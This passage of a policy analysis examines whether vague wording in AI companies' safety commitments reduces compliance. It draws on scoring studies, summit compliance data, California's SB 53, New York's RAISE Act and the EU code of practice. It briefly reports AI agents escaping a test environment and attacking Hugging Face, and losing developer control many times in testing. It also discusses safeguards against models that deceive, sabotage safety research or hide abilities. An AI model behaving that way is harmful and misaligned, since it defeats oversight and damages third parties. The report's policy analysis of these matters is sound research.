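0.533² + 0.467² ≈ 50%

of cases. The two researchers therefore achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Wang and colleagues partly blame the uneven detail in companies' documents, but they also name the ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement.

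Company frameworks have similar problems. Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller, updated frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and a clear statement of who makes decisions. There is therefore good evidence that AI commitments are ambiguous, although some clauses are much vaguer than others.

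### Comparing vague and specific promises

If ambiguity made companies less likely to act, vague promises should score lower than specific ones. The table compares ten indicators, though how vague a promise is remains partly a matter of judgement.

| Indicator | Wording | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | Fairly specific | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | Fairly specific | 15 |
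| Advance AI safety research | Vague | 12 |
| Protect children | Vague | 11 |
| Advance privacy | Vague | 10 |
| Report safety evaluations | Fairly specific | 5 |
| Cover all the listed risks in red-teaming | Fairly specific | 2 |
| Run an insider-threat programme | Fairly specific | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Vague | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | Vague | 0 |

The vague promises received between 0 and 12 points and the fairly specific ones between 2 and 16, so the two groups overlap. One of the two points for insider-threat programmes is Palantir's default point, so Anthropic is the only company with evidence of a programme.

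Wang and colleagues sometimes took several indicators from one passage, which comes close to holding the wording constant. For example, companies promised in a single sentence to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments". Although both parts of this promise were equally vague, nine companies got credit for sharing with other companies, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing with government. A company could earn the point for sharing with other companies by joining an industry group. The point for sharing with government required evidence of sharing non-public information, and OpenAI and Anthropic both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

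Another sentence committed companies "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams (an indicator that scored 2), advancing safety research (12), advancing privacy (10) and protecting children (11). All four commitments are vague, so vagueness alone cannot explain why the score for empowering teams is so much lower.

The scores also limit how much the wording could explain. Differences between indicators account for about 36% of the variation in the 480 scores, and differences between companies for about 14%. The remaining half comes from particular companies doing well or badly on particular indicators. Because the companies signed essentially the same text, wording cannot explain why some did better than others overall. If vague wording discourages all companies equally, it can explain at most about 36% of the variation, and that share also includes everything else that makes some promises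 harder to keep than others.

### Cost, reward, secrecy and capacity

Commercial incentives explain the top of the table better than the wording of the commitments does. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models. Only five reported safety evaluations, although that promise is part of the same commitment and about as specific. Safety evaluations cost money and may produce embarrassing results.

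Cost may also explain why companies were more likely to extend existing programmes than to start new ones. Seven had added AI systems to an existing scheme that rewards people for finding security flaws, while four had set up a new scheme or prize. Red-teaming that covers all the listed risks, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves, requires several kinds of experts, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for it.

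Secrecy probably lowers the scores for security, because companies have good reason not to describe how they protect their model weights. Secrecy may be a growing problem for studies that rely on public documents, since Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that developers increasingly share information privately.

Capacity differs between companies rather than between promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership directly helped companies on two indicators about sharing information, but leaving those out only narrows the gap from 34 percentage points to 30. The forum has also published technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so members may have had better guidance.

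Capacity here must mean more than size or wealth, since Anthropic scored 80% while Apple and Nvidia, which are much larger, scored 13% and 50%. Apple had only five months to produce evidence because it signed in July 2024. But the companies that signed in September 2023 had more than 15 months and still averaged 45%, compared with 69% for those that signed in July 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better matched what the earlier signatories already did.

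Any of these factors could make vague promises look less effective than they are. For example, if companies keep 80% of the promises that are easy to keep and 30% of those that are hard to keep, regardless of wording, but prefer to word the hard ones vaguely, then vague promises will be broken more often even though the vagueness has no effect.

| | Cheap promises | Expensive promises | Share kept |
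|---|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | 15 | 5 | 67.5% |
| Vague wording | 5 | 15 | 42.5% |

Vague promises fail more often in this example, but rewording them would not help. A researcher who ignored cost would wrongly attribute the 25-percentage-point gap to their wording.

Research on public health suggests that such patterns are common. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, an analysis of an English scheme of voluntary health pledges, notes that agreements of this kind usually contain vague commitments and have limited monitoring and reporting. If such an agreement fails, either feature could be the cause. An interviewee quoted in *A critical interrogation of the legitimacy of commercial actors in food policy* described a large food retailer that announced targets for salt, sugar and fat after it had already met them. If companies set precise targets only for things they have already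 done, those targets will be met whether or not precision makes companies more likely to follow through.

### How vagueness distorts the score

Vagueness can also raise or lower the score researchers give a promise. Wang and colleagues generally gave credit for constructive steps, even if a company's other behaviour conflicted with them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Almost any large technology company could list something under a promise this broad.

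They read other vague promises strictly. OpenAI and Microsoft launched a $2 million fund to improve AI literacy among voters and vulnerable groups. OpenAI got no credit for helping citizens understand AI, because the fund's stated aim was understanding AI's capabilities, while the commitment also covers its nature, limitations and impact. With a more generous reading, this indicator would not have scored zero.

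Precise wording can count against a company too. Salesforce had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no point for them, because the researchers found no evidence that the exercises covered the areas named in the commitment. Salesforce would probably have received the point if the commitment had been only to test its own models.

To see how large these distortions could be, suppose companies keep 60% of their promises, whatever the wording. The researchers then credit some of the kept promises and, by mistake, some of the unkept ones.

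| Promise and scoring | Credit when kept | Credit when not kept | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 80% | 5% | 50% |
| Vague, generous scoring | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Vague, strict scoring | 30% | 5% | 20% |

The invented figures in the last column differ by up to 58 percentage points, although the companies behaved identically. A low or high average for vague indicators could therefore reflect how strictly they were scored.

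*Privacy Washing* (2026), a study of contradictions within companies' privacy policies, considers a policy that warns that a company "may" share data with partners and later says that it shares data with advertisers. The two statements do not conflict, because "may" permits the sharing. Similarly, xAI could not break its promise that it "may" notify law enforcement, whether or not it did so. Researchers counting broken promises would therefore find none there, even though researchers looking for evidence of action might not find any.

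A commitment with a precise number is still ambiguous if its scope is unclear. In August 2025, xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Model Republic reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Whether xAI broke its commitment depends on which models the commitment covered.

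### Evidence from G7 and G20 summits

Researchers have tested whether wording affects compliance with a different set of voluntary promises, those that national leaders make at G7 and G20 summits. The G7 and G20 research groups led from the University of Toronto select priority commitments from each summit and score every member on each one as complying, making some progress or not complying. Their data include whether a commitment mentions a date and how binding its language is.

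Rapson and Kirton (2024), in *AI for Global Governance*, used 7,940 such assessments of G20 members. The percentages they report appear to be changes in the odds of compliance (the chance that a member complies divided by the chance that it doesn't). The table converts them into probabilities, starting from a 54% chance of compliance, which is the overall share of G20 commitments that members had fully met.

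| Feature of the commitment | Change in odds | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None of these features | – | 54% |
| More binding language | +37% | 62% |
| Timeframe of several years | −37% | 43% |
| Specific date | −40% | 41% |
| Sum of money to be raised | −55% | 35% |

Members were more likely to comply with commitments that used binding language, which fits the theory that clearer commitments work better. "Pledge" and "promise" count as highly binding, while "support" and "should" do not, much as "will" binds an AI company more than "may". But members were less likely to comply with commitments that included dates or sums of money, even though these also make a commitment clearer.

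*Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, an earlier analysis by the same researchers, Kirton and Rapson, also found lower compliance with dated commitments, by about 15%. They explain that a date makes compliance more difficult. A government that promises to reform a tax by June can be judged to have failed in July, even if it could have claimed progress for years without a deadline. Leaders may also set dates mainly for difficult tasks. Neither explanation implies that removing the date would make governments more likely to do the work.

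Bracht and Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing G7/8, G20 and BRICS Compliance*, come closest to testing target, date and owner together. Their regression has only 59 observations. Including a target made no significant difference. Naming an agent to carry out the commitment went with lower compliance (a coefficient of −0.198), and so did a timetable of several years (−0.270), but commitments with both did much better than those two results would suggest. The extra coefficient for the combination is +1.578, so the net effect of having both is

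−0.270 − 0.198 + 1.578 = +1.11

An owner and a timetable could plausibly work best together, because someone has to answer for missing the date, but the estimated effect is too large to believe. If the coefficients are on the research groups' usual scale of −1 to +1, adding 1.11 to the model's baseline of 0.54 gives 1.65, well above the maximum. Probably few commitments had both features, which would make the estimate unstable.

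Small samples limit much of this research. *Explaining G20 and BRICS Compliance* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018) found the highest compliance (+0.64) for commitments with ways for members to hold themselves accountable, but assessed only four of them. It assessed only two commitments with numerical targets, and these averaged +0.21. In an article from the Global Solutions Initiative, two commitments with multi-year timetables averaged 92% compliance, compared with 79% for those without, but Rapson and Kirton found the opposite in the larger set.

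Even the larger models leave most of the variation unexplained. Rapson and Kirton's model includes summit characteristics, economic conditions and commitment features, but explains only about 8% of the variation in G20 compliance. Jung's regression linked a lack of targets to weaker performance in US agencies, while in the summit data, commitments with dates are associated with weaker compliance. The effect of goal clarity seems to depend on the kind of clarity, the difficulty of the task and how researchers measure success.

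### An experiment on AI developers

An experiment can avoid the problem that people write difficult promises more vaguely, because the researcher decides who gets which wording. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with graduate students, most of whom had worked or interned in data science or software engineering. The students had to follow a written policy when explaining the decisions of an AI system that screens eyes for a complication of diabetes.

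The researchers randomly assigned 124 students to different versions of the policy. Some got one sentence asking for clear, accessible explanations. Others also got a detailed list of requirements, such as describing the system's limitations and how to report harm. The longer version made little difference, and students mostly wrote what came naturally to them. Hardly any named the organisation responsible for the system, although both versions asked for it. Many claimed to have complied when they plainly had not.

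In the next semester, 70 students received the detailed policy and were told that their grade would depend on compliance. Compliance rose on almost every requirement, but often not by much. Only 47% explained how to report misuse or harm, and 20% stated which personal data the system had used. The explanations also remained hard for patients and nurses to understand, so the students complied more without serving the policy's purpose much better.

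The comparison of policy texts is stronger evidence than the comparison of semesters, because only the texts were randomly assigned. But it does not isolate the effect of ambiguity, since the detailed policy added requirements as well as clarifying existing ones. Students doing homework are also in a different position from a company deciding whether to delay a product. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that clearer instructions are enough on their own. So is the fact that many US agencies failed to list their uses of AI by a set date, although the duty was clearly assigned.

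### From agencies to companies

The least-supported premise is that findings about agencies also hold for companies. Companies write many of their own commitments, can withdraw them and have products to sell. Research on food companies offers a more direct comparison because they also make voluntary promises that can conflict with sales.

*Benchmarking the nutrition-related commitments and practices of major Belgian food companies* (Van Dam, Reimes and Vandevijvere, 2022) scored 31 manufacturers, supermarkets and fast-food chains on how specific, comprehensive and transparent their commitments were. Scores ranged from 2% to 75%. The study also measured the companies' practices, such as the share of their products that were healthy or carried a nutrition label, and found no significant correlation between these practices and the strength of the commitments. *Benchmarking the nutrition-related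 commitments and practices of major French food companies* (Van Dam and Vandevijvere, 2022) repeated the exercise with 33 companies in France and also found that stronger commitments did not go with better practices.

These studies do not rule out a modest effect. With 31 companies in the Belgian study, a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.36 to be statistically significant. Jung found a correlation of 0.354 between lacking targets and achievement, so the Belgian study could easily have missed one that size. The food studies also combined specificity with other qualities, and they measured how healthy the products were, not whether each company kept its promises. A sweet manufacturer could keep a precise promise to cut sugar by 5% and still sell mostly unhealthy food.

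Keeping a promise also doesn't show that the promise changed anything. In *Getting England to be more physically active*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) examined pledges by businesses and other organisations to promote exercise. They judged that only 15% of the actions in the plans resulted from the scheme. Most of the rest were probably under way already. The perfect score for reporting what AI models can do may be similar, since companies had good reasons to advertise their models before they promised anything to the White House.

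### A better test

A convincing test would compare promises that differ in wording but are otherwise alike. Since no two promises are exactly alike, researchers could use a regression to adjust for the main differences:

log(p / (1 − p)) = company + b₁(no target) + b₂(no owner) + b₃(no date) + c₁(cost) + c₂(market reward) + c₃(secrecy) + wording

Here p is the probability that a company keeps a promise. The company term gives each company its own baseline, which accounts for its capacity and anything else that affects all its promises equally. The wording term accounts for whatever is specific to one text and shared by every company that signed it. If b₁ were −0.5, for example, the lack of a target would multiply the odds of keeping a promise by about 0.61, which would lower a 60% chance to 48%.

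As of early December 2026, no study appears to have run such a test on AI commitments. None of the White House passages that Wang and colleagues used names a responsible official or sets a calendar deadline. Because neither feature varies, a regression on their data cannot estimate the effect of either one.

The data set also has few examples of wording. Its 480 scores rate 16 companies on 30 indicators, and because some indicators share a passage, there are only 24 distinct texts. If every company scores badly on the same text, the reason might be that the text is vague or that it requires something expensive, and scoring more companies would not show which.

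Suppose a researcher divides the 30 indicators into 15 vague and 15 precise ones and compares their average scores. Because the indicator averages vary a lot, the two groups would have to differ by about 23 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Wrongly treating all 480 scores as independent would lower that threshold to 9 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, a study would need roughly 290 distinct wordings, assuming they vary as much as these do. The G20 research has a similar weakness, since Kirton and Rapson's 5,407 scores cover just 277 commitments.

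Researchers could find more wordings in company frameworks, the Seoul commitments and other voluntary codes. A clause in a company's own framework usually applies only to that company, so it would contribute one score instead of 16, and the study would need more clauses. Good controls for cost would explain some of the variation, which would reduce the number of clauses needed.

One group should first rate each promise's wording, cost, market reward and need for secrecy without knowing whether companies kept it. Otherwise, they might decide that a promise was vague because they know it failed. A different group should then judge fulfilment, preferably with access to company records, and record "no evidence" separately from "not done". Disagreement between scorers about whether a company kept a promise is a measure of evaluative ambiguity. Sorting the 117 initial disagreements in Wang and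 colleagues' study by indicator would be an easy way to start measuring it.

Researchers can also compare clauses when a company revises its framework. If the company changes "will" to "may" in one clause and leaves a similar clause alone, they can compare how the company acts on each clause before and after the revision. The company and the task stay the same, which rules out many rival explanations, but not all of them, because a company may loosen a clause when it already intends to stop following it.

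If the coefficients for missing targets, owners and dates shrink towards zero after controlling for cost and market reward, companies are probably vague about the promises they were least likely to keep anyway. The case for blaming the wording is much stronger if the coefficients stay large and behaviour changes only after a revision.

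## Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

In 2025, an AI company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than its reputation. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers for breaking theirs. New York will gain a similar power on 1 January 2027, and the EU has made safety frameworks one way of showing compliance with its AI Act. These laws give companies a new reason both to keep their commitments and to word them loosely.

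### What California's SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

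Companies must have a framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Smaller companies that train such models must still report on them and disclose incidents. The law does not cover models trained with less computing power, however capable they are.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and risks from the company's internal use of its own models, but it doesn't prescribe the approach. A company has to explain how it defines its thresholds but can set them wherever it likes. It also has to describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure it carries out the framework, without having to name anyone.

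The deadlines are much clearer. A company must publish a report on each new model no later than the model's release, and review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The deadline for summaries of internal-use risk assessments is looser. The company must send them to the state every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses.

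The 30-day rule makes changes visible but doesn't prevent them. A company can remove an inconvenient clause, explain why, and then be held only to the new wording.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law does not specify how to count violations.

### New York and the European Union

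Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53, under which companies supply most of the specifics themselves.

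New York's law differs from California's mainly because New York will have a regulator that can fill in details. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules. Under SB 53, California's emergency office has much narrower powers, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions. The law firm Davis Polk explains that large developers in New York must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, while all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents.

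The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms that such models could cause), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

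The code has stricter requirements for a framework's contents than the American laws do. Signatories choose their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do. Signatories must also assign responsibility for overseeing and owning risks, monitoring how the company manages them, and checking that the whole system works. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market. However, the law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

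| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: safety chapter of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Company sets and describes them | Company sets and describes them | Company sets measurable tiers based on capabilities |
| Responsible persons | Company describes its governance | Company describes its governance | Company assigns oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance |
| Main deadlines | Model report by release; changes to framework within 30 days | Largely follows California | Model report before the model goes on the market |
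| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | New office in the Department of Financial Services, for certain provisions | European Commission, through the AI Office |
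| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Code voluntary; the Act's duties began in August 2025 and its timetable allows fines from August 2026 |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* is the source for the New York penalty. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

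### A reason to write vaguely

Suppose a company could promise in its framework either to test each model for at least four weeks or to test it "appropriately". Stopping after three weeks would break the first promise but probably not the second. SB 53 allows both wordings and penalises only a breach, so a cautious lawyer would choose "appropriately".

A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company fails to do the testing it had in mind. If it does fail, the Attorney General has a 60% chance of proving a breach of the precise promise and a 10% chance of proving a breach of the vague one. With the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected costs are

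precise promise: 0.10 × 0.60 × $1,000,000 = $60,000

vague promise: 0.10 × 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Vague wording saves the company $50,000, which is trivial for a large developer. According to Model Republic, Anthropic's revenue was approaching an annual rate of $20 billion in early 2026, which works out to $1 million every 26 minutes. A large developer would probably worry more about subpoenas, bad publicity and a finding that it broke the law than about the fine.

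A larger fine would discourage breaches but also make vague wording more valuable.

| Maximum fine | Where the figure comes from | Expected saving from vague wording |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | SB 53 as passed | $50,000 |
| $10 million | An earlier version of SB 53 | $500,000 |
| $600 million | 3% of $20 billion, as under the EU's AI Act | $30 million |

Lawmakers who want higher penalties therefore also need minimum standards for what companies promise. The EU has both, at least for companies that sign the code. California reduced the maximum fine in its bill from $10 million late in the legislative process, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

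SB 53 limits vague drafting somewhat, because a company that left thresholds out of its framework would fail to cover a required topic. But the company could cover the topic by writing that it identifies dangerous models through "holistic expert judgement", and outsiders would learn almost nothing from that.

The law's ban on misleading statements is more useful. It covers materially false or misleading statements by large developers about catastrophic risk, or about how they implement and comply with their frameworks. A company with a vague framework therefore takes a legal risk if it describes its safeguards to customers as strict. But lawmakers added a late exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can more easily argue that its reading of a clause was reasonable if the clause can be read in many ways.

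Whistleblowers may weaken the incentive most, because they know what a vague clause meant inside the company. If managers had always treated "appropriate" testing as four weeks, an employee could tell the Attorney General. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks from retaliation if they report the company with reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on any investigation. Contractors are not protected, because lawmakers removed them from the bill.

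The state has no regular way to find breaches itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Audits could help, but SB 53 does not require them.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 seems consistent with the incentive. Model Republic, which presents the Midas Project's findings, reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. That framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The far more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Model Republic argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with the new framework, because it was so easy to follow.

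Anthropic may have had other reasons for keeping the documents separate. It revises its Responsible Scaling Policy often and might not have wanted each revision to change its legal obligations. The law also seems to have led some companies to publish fuller frameworks, though longer documents can easily contain weaker legal promises.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune reported that the framework requires OpenAI to put safeguards in place before it releases a model with that rating.

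The dispute concerned safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model working against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a clause that requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. They are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that the model's high rating was enough to trigger the clause, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

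OpenAI replied that the clause applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

| Reading of the clause | Model has long-range autonomy | Model lacks long-range autonomy |
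|---|---|---|
| Midas Project: a high cyber rating is enough | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| OpenAI: both conditions must hold | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

The readings differ only for a model with a high cyber rating and no long-range autonomy, and OpenAI said its model fit that description. Even under OpenAI's reading, someone has to establish whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and expert judgement, including its Safety Advisory Group's, and acknowledged that it had no definitive test. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

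If the required safeguards were missing, the chance that a court would find a breach is

r + (1 − r) × a

where r is the chance that it accepts the Midas Project's reading, and a is the chance that it finds the model had long-range autonomy. Suppose a is 20%. If the court is equally likely to accept either reading, the chance of a breach is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. If the clause had plainly required only a high cyber rating, the chance would be 100%. If it had plainly required both conditions, the chance would be 20%. OpenAI's conduct is the same in all three cases, and only the clarity and content of one condition have changed.

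It is also uncertain whether the safeguards were missing. According to Model Republic, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

Several critics rejected OpenAI's defence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him, and the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. This objection is strong whichever reading is right, because a company that interprets a clause while launching a product already knows which interpretation would allow the launch.

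The same ambiguity affects whether OpenAI complied with a second part of SB 53. If the clarification materially changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified framework and justify the change, but it had no such duty if the clarification only explained what the framework already meant.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced a case over the release since. In July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, according to Fortune. An official interpretation in February could have settled in advance what OpenAI had to do.

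### A more precise promise

OpenAI made a much clearer promise in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. It said it would assess each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each category. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not done this for any of its major releases since May. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no mention of the tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

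OpenAI again said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It called its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements. That answer is strongest for cyberattacks, because OpenAI did rate its models' cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, and much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says that framework does not assess.

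This allegation is easier to judge than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because anyone can search a safety report for a rating. When developers release a model, SB 53 also requires them to summarise the assessments they carry out under their frameworks and the results. OpenAI's reports included no summary of the tiers, which is hard to explain if it assigned them. If it did not, it seems to have broken its framework. OpenAI's best argument may be that the assessments it published served the same purpose under different names.

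The three releases could cost OpenAI up to $3 million if each one counts as a violation. If every missing tier counts separately, the maximum is

3 releases × 4 categories × $1 million = $12 million

Other companies' lawyers may conclude that OpenAI exposed itself to legal action by promising a specific rating. The law may therefore discourage specific promises unless the state also penalises frameworks that are too vague to check.

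### When the law itself is too narrow

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the incident fell outside SB 53.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to draw out that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, late changes limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Better drafting would not have helped, because the requirement for death or injury is already quite clear; lawmakers would have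 had to choose a broader rule.

Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen the law. The Attorney General had also opened a formal investigation into the attack. His office served an investigative subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

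In November he sued OpenAI. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of other incidents. No court has ruled on these claims.

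"Unfair" business practices and "nuisance" are much vaguer terms than anything in SB 53's definition of an incident, but they still gave the state a way to sue. A judge, rather than the defendant, decides what they mean. Vague wording in a company's framework is a bigger problem because the company usually interprets it first, often just before a launch.

### How detailed frameworks should be

California still has to decide how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, identifies three early choices that could shape the results for years: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

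The paper describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Companies know most about their own models, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The paper argues for this approach because premature rules could lock in policies that don't work, while waiting could leave the public exposed to serious risks.

If checking is the purpose, a framework needs enough detail for an official with access to the company's records to tell whether the company followed it. The GPT-5.3-Codex clause lacks that detail, because an official who knew everything OpenAI had done would still have had to guess whether the clause included a second condition. A better clause would state every condition that triggers the safeguards, what evidence would show whether each condition is met, who decides, and what the company does if the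 evidence is inconclusive.

More detail than this can be harmful. If a framework listed every test question, companies could train models to pass them, and the list would soon be out of date. A company could put the trigger, the decision-maker and the default in the framework, and list its current tests in an annex that it updates with each model. It would still have to publish and justify material changes, but readers could see immediately whether it had changed a test or the rule.

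Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, has argued that not prescribing standards may be a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to set the best ones. The American Enterprise Institute similarly considers transparency the right place to start. The pace of change is a good reason not to write test scores into a statute, but a weaker reason not to require companies to state their own conditions clearly, since companies already have the technical knowledge to do so.

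Model Republic proposes a middle course based on financial accounting. In the United States, an expert nonprofit writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's oversight, so companies do not write the rules for their own accounts. Jack Clark and the AI governance researcher Gillian Hadfield have suggested a similar system for AI, in which governments set the outcomes and licensed private bodies develop methods for reaching them.

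Hadfield was also one of four experts who advised California on its next steps. In November 2026 the state recommended setting its own baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommended broader incident reporting and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI systems in designing their own successors. Baseline standards would give companies less reason to draft vaguely, because they could no longer escape a duty by leaving it out of their frameworks. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt these recommendations. New York's new office may act sooner, since it can write rules without another law.

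Congress could override both states' laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In March 2026 the White House recommended legislation that would preempt state AI laws, and Model Republic reports that the White House plan included no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them. If Congress followed that plan and SB 53 fell within its scope, safety frameworks would be voluntary again in California, and companies there would no longer have to justify changes within 30 days or report incidents within 15 days.

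## Audits, compliance reviews and embedded assessors

Outside reviewers with access to a company's records could check whether it follows its safety framework, without waiting for a whistleblower or a news report. But most outsiders who examine AI companies assess something else.

An outside assessor can check whether a model is dangerous, whether a company's framework is adequate, or whether the company follows its framework. Suppose a framework requires a week of tests for biological risk and the company completes them on time. The company has complied, even if a week is too short and the model could help someone make a pathogen. Another company might skip its required tests and release a harmless model. An assessor who tested only that model would find nothing wrong, although skipping tests could be disastrous with a more capable one.

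Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally. Apollo does external evaluations, so it has an interest in this argument. But many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model it runs, and testing the model cannot check those procedures.

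### The 2025 proposal

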